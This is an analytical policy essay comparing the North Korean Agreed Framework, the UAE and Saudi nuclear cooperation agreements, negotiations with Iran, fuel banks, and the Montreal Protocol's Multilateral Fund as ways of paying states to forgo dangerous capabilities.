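According to Lawrence, the small reactor could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The rule of thumb used for CIRUS gives a similar result, since 25 megawatts of heat for 300 days yields about 7.5 kilograms. The eight-year freeze therefore prevented the production of up to about eight bombs' worth of plutonium.

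The larger reactors mattered far more. With all three running, North Korea could have made enough plutonium for about thirty bombs a year. If it had finished them by the end of 1999 and run them at full power, it would have had material for about ninety bombs by the end of 2002, or about thirty if it had finished them two years later. Both totals may be too high. North Korea's economy was collapsing and a famine began in the mid-1990s, so it might have finished the reactors much later or never.

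The freeze did not remove North Korea's existing plutonium. Samore told the Senate in 1995 that the fuel unloaded the year before contained 25 to 30 kilograms, enough for about three bombs at the IAEA's working figure of 8 kilograms each. That fuel was not due to leave the country until the nuclear components arrived, so it was still at Yongbyon in 2002, and North Korea then reprocessed it. But by that time the two larger reactors were in ruins after years of neglect, so this part of the restraint outlasted the agreement. Lawrence calculates that North Korea had given up more than 98 per cent of its emerging plutonium complex, which is also the two reactors' share of the planned electrical capacity.

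### Why the deal collapsed

Many American analysts believe that North Korea meant to cheat from the start. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that prohibited enrichment. A secret enrichment programme therefore broke the deal on any ordinary reading. Samore and Mitchell Reiss, another American who negotiated with North Korea, told Lawrence that cheating was the only cause of the collapse. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. This proved that its interest in enrichment was serious, but did not show how far the programme had got by 2002.

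The dates fit this explanation poorly. Lawrence reports that North Korea had done only modest centrifuge studies when it proposed the trade in 1993, and that the work then lay dormant until 1997. If North Korea had wanted the bomb above everything else, it would have had to let its best source of plutonium decay to buy time for a uranium programme that barely existed. Lawrence considers this incoherent and reads the 1997 purchases as a hedge by a government that had begun to doubt American promises. His argument depends on intelligence about when a secret programme started, which could easily be wrong. North Korea also kept its spent fuel, so it never gave up the means to make its first few bombs.

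Defenders of the deal blame the United States, and North Korea did have grounds for doubt before it resumed enrichment work. By 1997 the supply agreement had come late, most trade restrictions were still in place and the reactor site was only just opening. But the oil did arrive, and its lateness is a weak excuse for secretly breaking a promise. The secrecy also undermines the idea that the programme was a bargaining tool, because a secret hedge puts no pressure on the other side to deliver and looks just like cheating when discovered.

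The schedule is a better explanation. Suppose North Korea thought there was a 10 per cent chance each year that the United States would abandon the deal. In 1994, reactors due in nine years would have had a 0.9⁹ ≈ 39 per cent chance of arriving. If the date slipped by five years, the chance would fall to 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 23 per cent. This would lower p in the acceptance inequality by about two fifths, even though nobody had broken a promise. The United States also had to wait for what it wanted most, because full inspections and dismantlement depended on construction. After eight years, it still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1994.

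This explanation fits the events better than either accusation. The exchange of oil for the freeze, which both sides could check within months, lasted through eight years of late oil deliveries and ended within weeks after the oil was cut off. The exchange of reactors for dismantlement never began. But a badly designed schedule does not rule out bad faith, and North Korea may have wanted both the reactors and a bomb.

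38 North's *KEDO* (2021) argues that a nearly finished reactor would have given North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-il, a real choice between electricity and weapons before he had tested a nuclear weapon. Lawrence thinks that a larger American investment would have made the deal harder to abandon. Both arguments are plausible, but South Korea and Japan had paid most of the reactors' cost and still agreed to suspend them, so past spending does not commit a government to a project it no longer expects to succeed.

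### Libya and Ukraine

People who argue that promises to disarming states are unreliable usually cite Libya and Ukraine. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, whom they then killed. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the earlier deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion. Others reply that Libya had no bomb and was years from building one, that it received the sanctions relief and diplomatic relations it had bargained for, and that nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi in a civil war. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union and agreed to send them to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea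 in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Those who doubt that the weapons would have saved Ukraine point out that Moscow controlled the launch codes, and that the United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine. However, Ukraine might have gained control of the warheads in time, and Russia did break its own promise. Ukraine also received reactor fuel in exchange for the warheads, and Russia could not take back fuel that had been used.

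## Reactor deals that rule out enrichment

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member run enrichment and reprocessing plants if inspectors can visit them. In a narrower bargain, the recipient gets power reactors and fuel, and legally gives up both processes. The Agreed Framework set similar terms for North Korea, but North Korea had already built its own reactors and reprocessing plant, so it had more to give up than a state that has built nothing.

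A government that only wants electricity should lose little by giving up enrichment. Engineers measure the effort of separating isotopes in separative work units. As a rule of thumb, a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 120,000 units a year, while a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes 5,000 to 6,000. A plant that could fuel one reactor could therefore supply about twenty bombs a year. Small plants make little commercial sense, since one sized for a bomb a year would meet only about 5 per cent of the reactor's needs. Winkie and Cohen (2026) point out in *Nuclear deal that would permit uranium enrichment by Saudi Arabia in limbo* that most countries whose reactors need enriched uranium buy it abroad. It arrives in sealed shipments under international supervision.

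### What the Emirates gave up

American law requires a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government before American companies can export reactors or fuel. This is called a 123 agreement, after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States and the United Arab Emirates signed one in January 2009, then renegotiated it, mainly to add a ban on enrichment and reprocessing. They signed the new version on 21 May, and it took effect on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

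The Emirates had announced in 2008 that they would rely on foreign fuel. Article 7 of the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) made this policy a legal obligation, the first of its kind in an American agreement. It forbids the Emirates to have "sensitive nuclear facilities" on their territory or to do anything there "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing. These facilities include heavy water plants and factories for plutonium fuel. The wording leaves much less room for argument than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on "manufacture", since even preparatory work on enrichment would violate the agreement.

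If the Emirates break the ban, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of everything it supplied, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. It would have to pay fair market value for whatever it took back. Removing components from a working power station would be slow and need Emirati help, so losing future fuel and services is the more realistic penalty. In exceptional circumstances, the United States can also require the Emirates to send plutonium-bearing spent fuel abroad.

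The agreement with the Emirates runs for 30 years, but Article 7, which bans enrichment, still applies after that if American equipment or material is in the country and usable. On paper, at least, the Emirates cannot escape the ban by letting the agreement lapse, whereas a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keep its plants without the treaty's inspections.

Article 7 bans French as well as American enrichment plants on Emirati soil, although critics objected in 2009, according to Arms Control Today, that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers such as France. But only the United States can enforce the ban, and a French company could go on trading with the Emirates after a breach.

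### The reactors at Barakah

Ten days after the agreement took effect, the Emirates chose a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast west of Abu Dhabi. The contract was worth about $20 billion. American consent still mattered because the Korean design is based on an American one and uses some American components.

Construction began in July 2012, and the first reactor sent power to the grid in August 2020, about three years late. The four units entered commercial operation in April 2021, March 2022, February 2023 and September 2024. Together they have a capacity of 5,600 megawatts and produce about 40 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the country's electricity.

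In 2012 the Emirates' nuclear company signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six foreign suppliers for its first fifteen years of fuel, so the country did not rely on the United States alone. The contracts average around $200 million a year, or half a US cent per kilowatt-hour at present output. A domestic enrichment plant would have been expensive to build and could have saved only part of this small sum.

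The reactors did add to the country's latent capability. The Emirates now have trained operators and regulators, and the four reactors make more than a tonne of plutonium a year. But the plutonium stays inside the spent fuel, and the country has no plant to extract it. The agreement allows the Emirates to send spent fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing, but they would need further American consent to get the recovered plutonium back.

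The Emirates probably did not much want the enrichment they gave up. Nour Eid, a researcher quoted by DW, thinks nuclear power appealed to them mainly for the prestige of being the first Arab country to develop it, rather than for military reasons. In Benson's terms, they look like a "normal" aspirant, for whom a modest offer is enough. Barakah shows that a provider can deliver on this kind of bargain, but it is much weaker evidence that reactors would satisfy a government that badly wanted enrichment.

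### Equal terms for neighbours

A government that renounces enrichment may regret it if a neighbour later gets reactors without doing the same. The Emirati agreement addresses this with a clause modelled on the 1981 American agreement with Egypt. The United States confirms that it will not give any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East a cooperation agreement with better terms than the Emirates have.

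Under the clause, the Emirates can ask for details of the better terms and then for consultations on "the possibility of amending" their own. Any change needs American consent, and Article 7 stays in force meanwhile. The clause still matters, because the United States would breach its promise of equal terms if it refused to change anything. News reports tend to overstate the remedy. CNN, for example, describes a right to "renegotiate and amend".

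The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran first raised the issue because it allowed Iran to enrich. Dawn reports that at a hearing that September, a congressman asked Frank Klotz, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, whether the Emirates had sought release from their ban. Klotz said he knew of no such request. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him his country no longer felt bound, but the embassy said its formal position had not changed. The clause probably did not apply anyway, because the Iran deal was not a cooperation agreement of the kind it describes.

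### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia has wanted different terms from the start. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom meant to "go for the full cycle", from mining uranium to enriching and using it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that if Iran gets a nuclear weapon, Saudi Arabia will follow. Negotiations with the United States lasted about a decade and ended in October 2025. The two countries' energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

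| | Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Banned on Emirati territory | No ban |
| American enrichment technology | Excluded | No duty to supply it, but a possible route to cooperation after a two-year joint study |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol required before any exports | Separate bilateral arrangement |
| Length | 30 years | About 30 years |

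The Additional Protocol in the third row is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, so that inspectors can look for undeclared facilities as well as check declared ones. More than 140 states have one. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that Argentina and Brazil are the only existing U.S. nuclear partners without one, and they have a regional inspection system. The Saudi arrangement involves the IAEA but appears to cover only sites where the United States and Saudi Arabia cooperate. It may therefore miss an undeclared plant, which is what the Additional Protocol is best at finding.

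The agreement allows enrichment up to 20 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The 2015 deal limited Iran to 3.67 per cent. Natural uranium contains 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 3.67 per cent leaves about 26 of them, and enrichment to 20 per cent leaves only four, so at 20 per cent most of the work towards bomb material is done. Some research reactors and newer designs use fuel near 20 per cent, but the large American reactors that Saudi Arabia is expected to buy use less than 5 per cent.

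Saudi Arabia may still not enrich uranium soon. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was no near-term reason for it, since the kingdom does not yet have a reactor. Menton finds it hard to imagine the joint study concluding that a Saudi plant is justified, and thinks the study may just postpone the question. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study finds against a plant, Saudi Arabia would be free to enrich alone or with another partner after ten years. If that is right, the United States has at most delayed Saudi enrichment.

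A positive answer might lead to a plant in Saudi Arabia that Americans build and run without sharing the technology with the Saudis. Davenport doubts that the Americans could prevent leaks or secure the plant in a war. In a July policy brief, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict limits, warned that the Saudis might seize such a plant and that a future president might have to destroy it. An operator's promise to leave offers little protection if the host keeps the building.

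The provider's promise also looks unreliable. After the signing, President Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition. He also wrote that there would be "no enrichment", although the text describes a path to it. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted in early December that the agreement would take effect that month, because opponents would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to overcome a veto. But the Democrats won both houses in November, and the new Congress could still obstruct the agreement through oversight and budgets. A Saudi planner has to allow for all of this when estimating p.

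Once in force, the Saudi agreement seems to meet the conditions of the Emirati clause. Saudi Arabia accepts neither the enrichment ban nor the Additional Protocol, so its terms are plainly less demanding than the Emirates' on both points. Washington could reply that it has not promised anyone an enrichment plant, but this would not explain why the Emirates are legally barred from building one and Saudi Arabia is not. The clause does not release the Emirates automatically, and they may not want release, since they have cheap fuel and a reputation that makes suppliers comfortable. They could still use the clause to ask for something else.

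Other countries may ask as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* describes a slippery slope from the Emirates to the next buyer. Menton adds that Washington has already shown that it is open to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. However, what officials call the "gold standard", renouncing both processes and accepting the Additional Protocol, was always closer to an aspiration than a rule. Only two of the 26 American agreements now in force meet it, those with the Emirates and Taiwan.

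### Offers to Iran

Iran already had enrichment plants, so the negotiators of 2015 settled for limits. Under its agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran would for fifteen years enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years it would run only about 5,060 older centrifuges at its main plant. It also agreed to rebuild a heavy water reactor to produce much less plutonium, and to allow closer inspections. In return, it received sanctions relief and access to tens of billions of dollars of its own frozen money.

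Each of those centrifuges did a little under one separative work unit a year, so together they did about 4,500. That was about 4 per cent of what one large power reactor needs, but nearly enough for a bomb. American officials estimated that a breakout would take at least a year, up from two or three months before the deal. The remaining plant had almost no value for producing electricity, but by keeping it Iran could say that it had kept its right to enrich, and could expand the plant if the other side defaulted.

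Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and regional conduct. Iran waited about a year, then began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. American sanctions relief had depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so a new president could end it without Congress. Iran could respond by enriching more because it still had its centrifuges, an option that a state with no enrichment plants would not have had.

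In the spring of 2025 the United States and Iran negotiated through Oman. American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional consortium to enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours. The members would own the plant jointly and share its fuel. Iran would then have a fuel supply that no single government could easily cut off, and foreign partners on site could notice misuse. The difficulty was where to put the plant, because Iran insisted on enriching on its own soil and American officials publicly demanded that enrichment there end.

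Earlier joint ventures gave both sides reasons for caution. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment venture, and took an indirect stake of about 10 per cent. The arrangement broke down after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any enriched uranium. Shared plants can also allow enrichment technology to spread. A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium, and took them to Pakistan.

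Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites nine days later. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. If enriched further, the full amount would be enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's working figure.

In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed an interim deal to end the war that had begun in February. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed fifteen days later.

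Reports from November differ on what the United States would accept. On 9 November, Kommersant's *Al Arabiya* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed claim that the United States would allow enrichment to 3.67 per cent, and that a larger deal would release $6 billion to $9 billion of Iranian assets. Later that month, Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, also citing Al Arabiya, reported that the United States was demanding a written promise from Iran not to resume enrichment. The American position may have hardened, or one of the reports may be wrong.

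Araghchi wants to keep the highly enriched uranium in Iran, though officials have mentioned diluting it under IAEA supervision, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). He also asks what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed. Offering reactors and fuel would not remove that risk, and the American record since 2018 makes any promise not to attack again hard to believe. The United States also has reason to distrust Iran, which built its first large enrichment plants in secret.

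The Saudi agreement complicates the American demand that Iran give up enrichment. FDD argues that granting Riyadh enrichment rights would make it far harder to persuade Tehran to renounce its own, and the Republican senator John Barrasso has made the same point. Iranian negotiators will almost certainly notice that their rival has obtained a possible path to enriching uranium to 20 per cent.

### Guaranteeing the fuel

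A state that cannot enrich uranium has to trust others to supply its reactor fuel. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters guarantee fuel at reasonable cost to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Under the Emirati agreement, the United States "shall endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" steps to ensure a reliable supply, which falls well short of a guarantee.

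An international reserve is meant to be more credible because no single supplier controls it. The IAEA's fuel bank is at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The investor Warren Buffett pledged the first $50 million through NTI in 2006, on condition that governments add $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* presents the fund as insurance against supply disruptions. The bank opened in 2017 and received its uranium in late 2019.

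The IAEA's fuel bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for the first full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. An IAEA member can buy from the bank at market prices if its normal supply fails and it cannot find another. The buyer must have full safeguards and no unresolved questions about its compliance. Russia keeps a similar reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk, and the United States has a larger one.

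These reserves protect against only some kinds of failure. The bank can help if a supplier goes bankrupt or breaks a contract in a trade dispute. But a buyer whose supplier stops deliveries because it accuses the buyer of cheating may also fail the compliance test, and this is the cutoff that a government like Iran's fears most. The bank also stores uranium as a chemical compound, which a manufacturer still has to make into fuel assemblies that fit the reactor, and few companies can do so for any given design.

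A fuel-supply guarantee is not worth much to a country in good standing. If a fuel cutoff stopped the Emirates' Barakah plant for a year, and replacing its 40 terawatt-hours cost $50 per megawatt-hour, the bill would be $2 billion. If the chance of this is 1 per cent a year, a perfect guarantee is worth about $20 million a year. The Emirates can get much of the same protection by using several suppliers and storing spare fuel.

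No state has to renounce enrichment to use the Kazakh fuel bank. Developing countries had objected to such a condition for the same reasons that they defend the "inalienable right" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's board left their rights intact when it approved the bank in 2010. Most governments choose not to enrich but keep the legal right to start, which requires nothing of them. A government that values that right for status, bargaining power or a possible future weapon will not give it up in exchange for guaranteed fuel.

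### Whether rival suppliers make the ban impossible

Saudi Arabia could buy reactors from other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* lists Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian companies as approved bidders in July 2024. The kingdom has long said it could turn to China or Russia, neither of which demands the assurances that Washington usually does, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. On this view, an American government that insists on a ban will lose the sale, its inspectors' access and its influence over the programme for decades. A decade of talks under three presidencies did not change the Saudi position.

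The argument is weaker than it looks, because a supplier that sells reactors without requiring a ban on enrichment may still refuse to sell enrichment technology. Menton notes that neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in giving customers that technology. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which both belong, has generally told its members not to transfer it to a state without the Additional Protocol. If Riyadh had bought Russian reactors, it would probably have avoided a legal ban but still had to develop enrichment on its own.

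The threat to switch suppliers may also have been partly a bluff. Saudi Arabia made it for years but never signed a reactor contract with China or Russia. In a February brief opposing the deal, FDD (2026) pointed out that the kingdom relies on the United States for economic and defence support worth billions, and urged Washington to insist on the ban. The United States also has some influence over Korean sales because the Korean design contains American technology, so not every bidder was an independent alternative.

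Suppliers competed in 2009 too, when French, Korean and American companies all wanted the Emirati contract, but the Emirates had already decided they did not need enrichment and renounced it anyway. Saudi Arabia has a rival that enriches uranium and a crown prince who talks about matching it, so Riyadh would give up more by renouncing enrichment. Competition makes a ban harder to obtain because the buyer can turn to another seller, but the buyer's wish to keep the option to enrich seems to matter more.

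Insisting on a ban would probably have risked the contract, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a ban was worth that risk. The Saudi agreement reportedly gives American companies a period of exclusivity, which might keep out other suppliers of enrichment technology during that time. Competition is a weaker explanation for dropping the Additional Protocol, because nearly all of America's other nuclear partners have accepted it, including many that could have bought their reactors elsewhere.

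## The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) never had the strategic appeal of uranium enrichment, an option Saudi Arabia wants to keep partly because Iran has enriched uranium. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, blow insulating foam and clean circuit boards, and most would have accepted any replacement that worked as well and cost no more. But CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

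The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The cut would achieve little if other countries increased theirs by the same amount.

### Why China and India stayed out

By June 1990 the treaty had 60 members, which together made and used more than 90 per cent of the world's ozone-destroying chemicals, according to the *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990). China and India had not joined. Both used few CFCs per person, but they could make their own and expected to need many more refrigerators.

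The treaty let developing members use up to 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. China and India had about 2 billion people between them, so at that level they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year. The world used roughly a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s. Growth in these two countries could therefore have cancelled the entire cut agreed in Montreal.

The 1987 treaty let developing countries below the 0.3 kilogram limit delay their cuts for ten years, and richer members promised help in general terms. The preamble, in the text published by FCDO (1990), the British foreign ministry, refers to developing countries' needs "for these substances", meaning the chemicals the treaty was meant to restrict. A country that accepted the delay would still have to replace its factories later, at its own expense.

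A few Western chemical companies owned many of the patents on substitutes. Indian officials argued that the countries that had caused nearly all the damage should pay to stop it. China and India could also wait, because they would benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not they joined.

### What London added

The treaty's members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990. China and India, which had not joined, also sent delegations. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, told the meeting that two of the industrialising countries still outside the treaty had over a third of the world's people. He said such countries needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase" of development.

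The members agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and kept the ten-year delay for developing countries. They also created the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries would finance. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The negotiators intended the extra money for China and India, about $40 million each, though the text names no country. Donors would owe it only if the two joined, and both governments knew roughly what joining was worth. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, made a similarly conditional offer of at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

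The United States, the largest donor, pledged $13.3 million a year, very little compared with what it stood to gain. *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), by the economist Scott Barrett, cites an American government estimate that put the country's benefits from the Montreal Protocol at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, and its costs at $21 billion. Such estimates are rough, but even benefits a hundred times smaller would have exceeded the costs.

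London also extended the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990), members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. They would later have to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. However, they could exempt a non-member from these restrictions if it proved it was following the treaty's limits.

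India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries but that the new text met many of their concerns. She and China's delegate both promised to recommend it to their governments. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, despite some remaining doubt about the provider's promise. One non-member had pointed out in London that the fund was a temporary three-year arrangement and that technology transfer was not assured. The members made the fund permanent in November 1992.

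### How the treaty ties compliance to payment

Article 5 of the amended treaty states that developing countries' capacity to meet the limits "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and on the transfer of technology. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the Secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because this help has been inadequate. The members must consider the case at their next meeting. Until they decide, they cannot use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country.

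The clause does not release anyone automatically. "Will depend" could be a legal condition or just a prediction. The members decide what to do about each complaint, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the industrial ones. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore dismiss a complaint or excuse a country on their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable procedure for members that think suppliers have neglected Article IV.

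The same voting rule applies in the Executive Committee, which runs the fund. It has seven members from each group, so if everyone votes, any four members of one group can block a decision. The committee sets the rules on eligible costs, supervises spending and approves the larger projects. Several developing countries had asked for a committee under the members' direct authority, while one large prospective donor wanted the World Bank to finance the investments and objected to a new bureaucracy. As a compromise, the World Bank and United Nations agencies carry out projects under the committee's supervision.

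Donors insisted that the fund should not commit them to similar payments elsewhere, and the treaty describes the fund as "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental problems. They also accepted that their contributions should be additional to other aid. A government that receives a $10 million grant but loses $10 million of ordinary aid has gained nothing by complying. However, it is hard to verify that contributions are additional when aid budgets change every year.

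None of this forces donors to pay. The Soviet Union was supposed to provide almost 12 per cent of the first budget, but it broke up in 1991, and Russia and several of its neighbours paid very little for years afterwards. The fund survived because other donors paid most of what they owed. KEDO, the consortium that supplied North Korea's oil, was more fragile because it relied heavily on one reluctant legislature.

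### Pricing a factory conversion

The fund pays "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of using a permitted technology in place of a banned one. The list adopted in London includes new equipment, patents, retraining, the early retirement of old machinery and, for a limited period, higher running costs. The committee must choose the most cost-effective option and take account of any savings. The treaty's current text, published by the Ozone Secretariat, excludes costs that a recipient chooses to cover from another international fund.

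In 1995 the committee limited what it would pay per kilogram of CFCs that a project eliminated. For factories making household refrigerators, the limit was $13.76. The calculation below applies that limit to a hypothetical factory that makes 100,000 refrigerators a year and uses a kilogram of CFCs in each, mostly to blow the insulating foam.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New foam and cooling equipment | $1,100,000 |
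| Safety systems and retraining | $200,000 |
| More expensive materials, $2 per refrigerator for one year | $200,000 |
| Less improvements the owner would have bought anyway | −$300,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,200,000 |

The conversion costs $12 per kilogram ($1,200,000 divided by 100,000 kilograms), which is within the limit, so the fund can pay the full amount. If the conversion had cost $1,500,000, the fund would have paid at most $1,376,000 and the owner would have had to pay the other $124,000. The fund also does not pay for the share of a factory that belongs to a company from an industrial country. If such a company owned a quarter of this factory, the grant would fall to $900,000.

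The grant is meant to leave the owner about as well off as before. In deciding how much to offer, the committee faces a much smaller version of the problem Benson described, in which a government cannot tell how badly an aspirant wants the bomb. Engineers can visit a factory, count its machines and ask suppliers for prices. Owners may still exaggerate their costs, and the deduction for improvements they would have bought anyway is partly guesswork.

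Paying factories to stop using CFCs could encourage investors to build more factories that use them. The committee therefore refused to pay for converting any capacity installed after 25 July 1995, so owners would have to convert newer capacity without a grant.

The fund also paid to close the plants that made CFCs. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million over about a decade. China was producing roughly 50,000 tonnes a year, so it received about $3 for each kilogram of annual production it gave up. Each yearly instalment depended on verified cuts in output.

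### Costs and results

Donors paid the Multilateral Fund more than $4 billion between 1991 and the early 2020s. KEDO had expected to spend a similar sum, $4.6 billion, on two reactors for North Korea, though in 1990s dollars. UNEP FI's *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%* (2002) describes the fund's three-year package, which was intended to halve developing countries' production and use of CFCs by 2005. These countries stopped nearly all remaining CFC production by 2010, the treaty's deadline.

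Countries worldwide have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This figure includes the industrial countries, which received nothing from the fund. It shows that the treaty as a whole has worked, but not how much the grants contributed.

The Multilateral Fund receives new money every three years, after an expert panel estimates how much developing countries will need. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million. For 2027 to 2029, the panel estimated that they would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members agreed on $695 million at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate.

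Only $360 million of this is new. The other $335 million was left over from earlier budgets. EIA, a group that investigates environmental crime, reports that the United States had repeatedly called the previous replenishment too high and had predicted that the committee would approve little more than half of it. The large unspent balance gives that complaint some support. Adjusted for US inflation since 1990, however, $360 million is worth less than the $160 million the fund started with.

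Most of this money is for phasing out the chemicals that replaced CFCs. As countries gave up CFCs, many switched first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, mainly because they were replacing the older chemicals. The treaty's members agreed that year to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent over the following decades, and 175 of the 198 members have ratified the change. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries.

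### Money, trade limits and cheap substitutes

Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. Each time a country joins, those still outside lose access to another market. A country loses little by staying out when membership is small, but beyond some point every remaining outsider does better by joining. The threat is believable because members gain from carrying it out. Without the trade ban, members could cut their own CFC production but keep buying CFC products from abroad, and factories could move to non-member countries. Barrett regards the payments as a necessary complement to the trade limits, because they made the treaty worthwhile and fair for developing countries that would otherwise have faced only the threat.

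The economist Ulrich Wagner studied when governments ratified the treaty. He modelled ratification as a timing game in which each government's decision can make joining more or less attractive to the others, and found signs that ratification by some governments encouraged others to join. Barrett's explanation predicts this, but the same pattern would be expected if governments were copying their neighbours or responding to the same scientific news. Ratification dates alone therefore cannot show that the trade limits were responsible.

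The London record suggests that China and India needed the money to join. The treaty already contained a grace period and trade limits in 1987, but neither country joined until after the fund was created, when both did so within two years. The trade limits could also explain this timing, because they were beginning to take effect. The import ban started in 1990, and India joined about six months before the export ban.

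South Korea was also outside the treaty in 1990, and it depended on selling electronics, cars and appliances to members. It joined in February 1992 and has not taken money from the fund. The trade limits were apparently enough to bring it in, because so much of its export trade was at risk. The limits threatened less of India's economy, since most Indian refrigerators were sold in India and Indian companies could make the CFCs for them.

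Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman (1996) called the fund a "partial success story" in a study of its early years. They found that it had helped persuade important developing countries to join the protocol, but that projects were slow to start and that donors and recipients argued about which costs to count. This is a fair judgement for the mid-1990s, when developing countries had not yet reached their first limits. The study predates the agreements to close CFC plants in China and India, which removed far more production than any single factory conversion.

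Both the money and the trade limits would have achieved less if CFCs had been hard to replace. Replacing them cost much less than many companies had predicted. Electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to assemble them so they needed no cleaning, and some saved money. Refrigerator makers found that ordinary hydrocarbons could replace CFCs as refrigerants and in making insulating foam, provided the factory guarded against fire. As industrial countries stopped making CFCs, a developing country that kept using them also risked being left with outdated products and few suppliers of spare parts.

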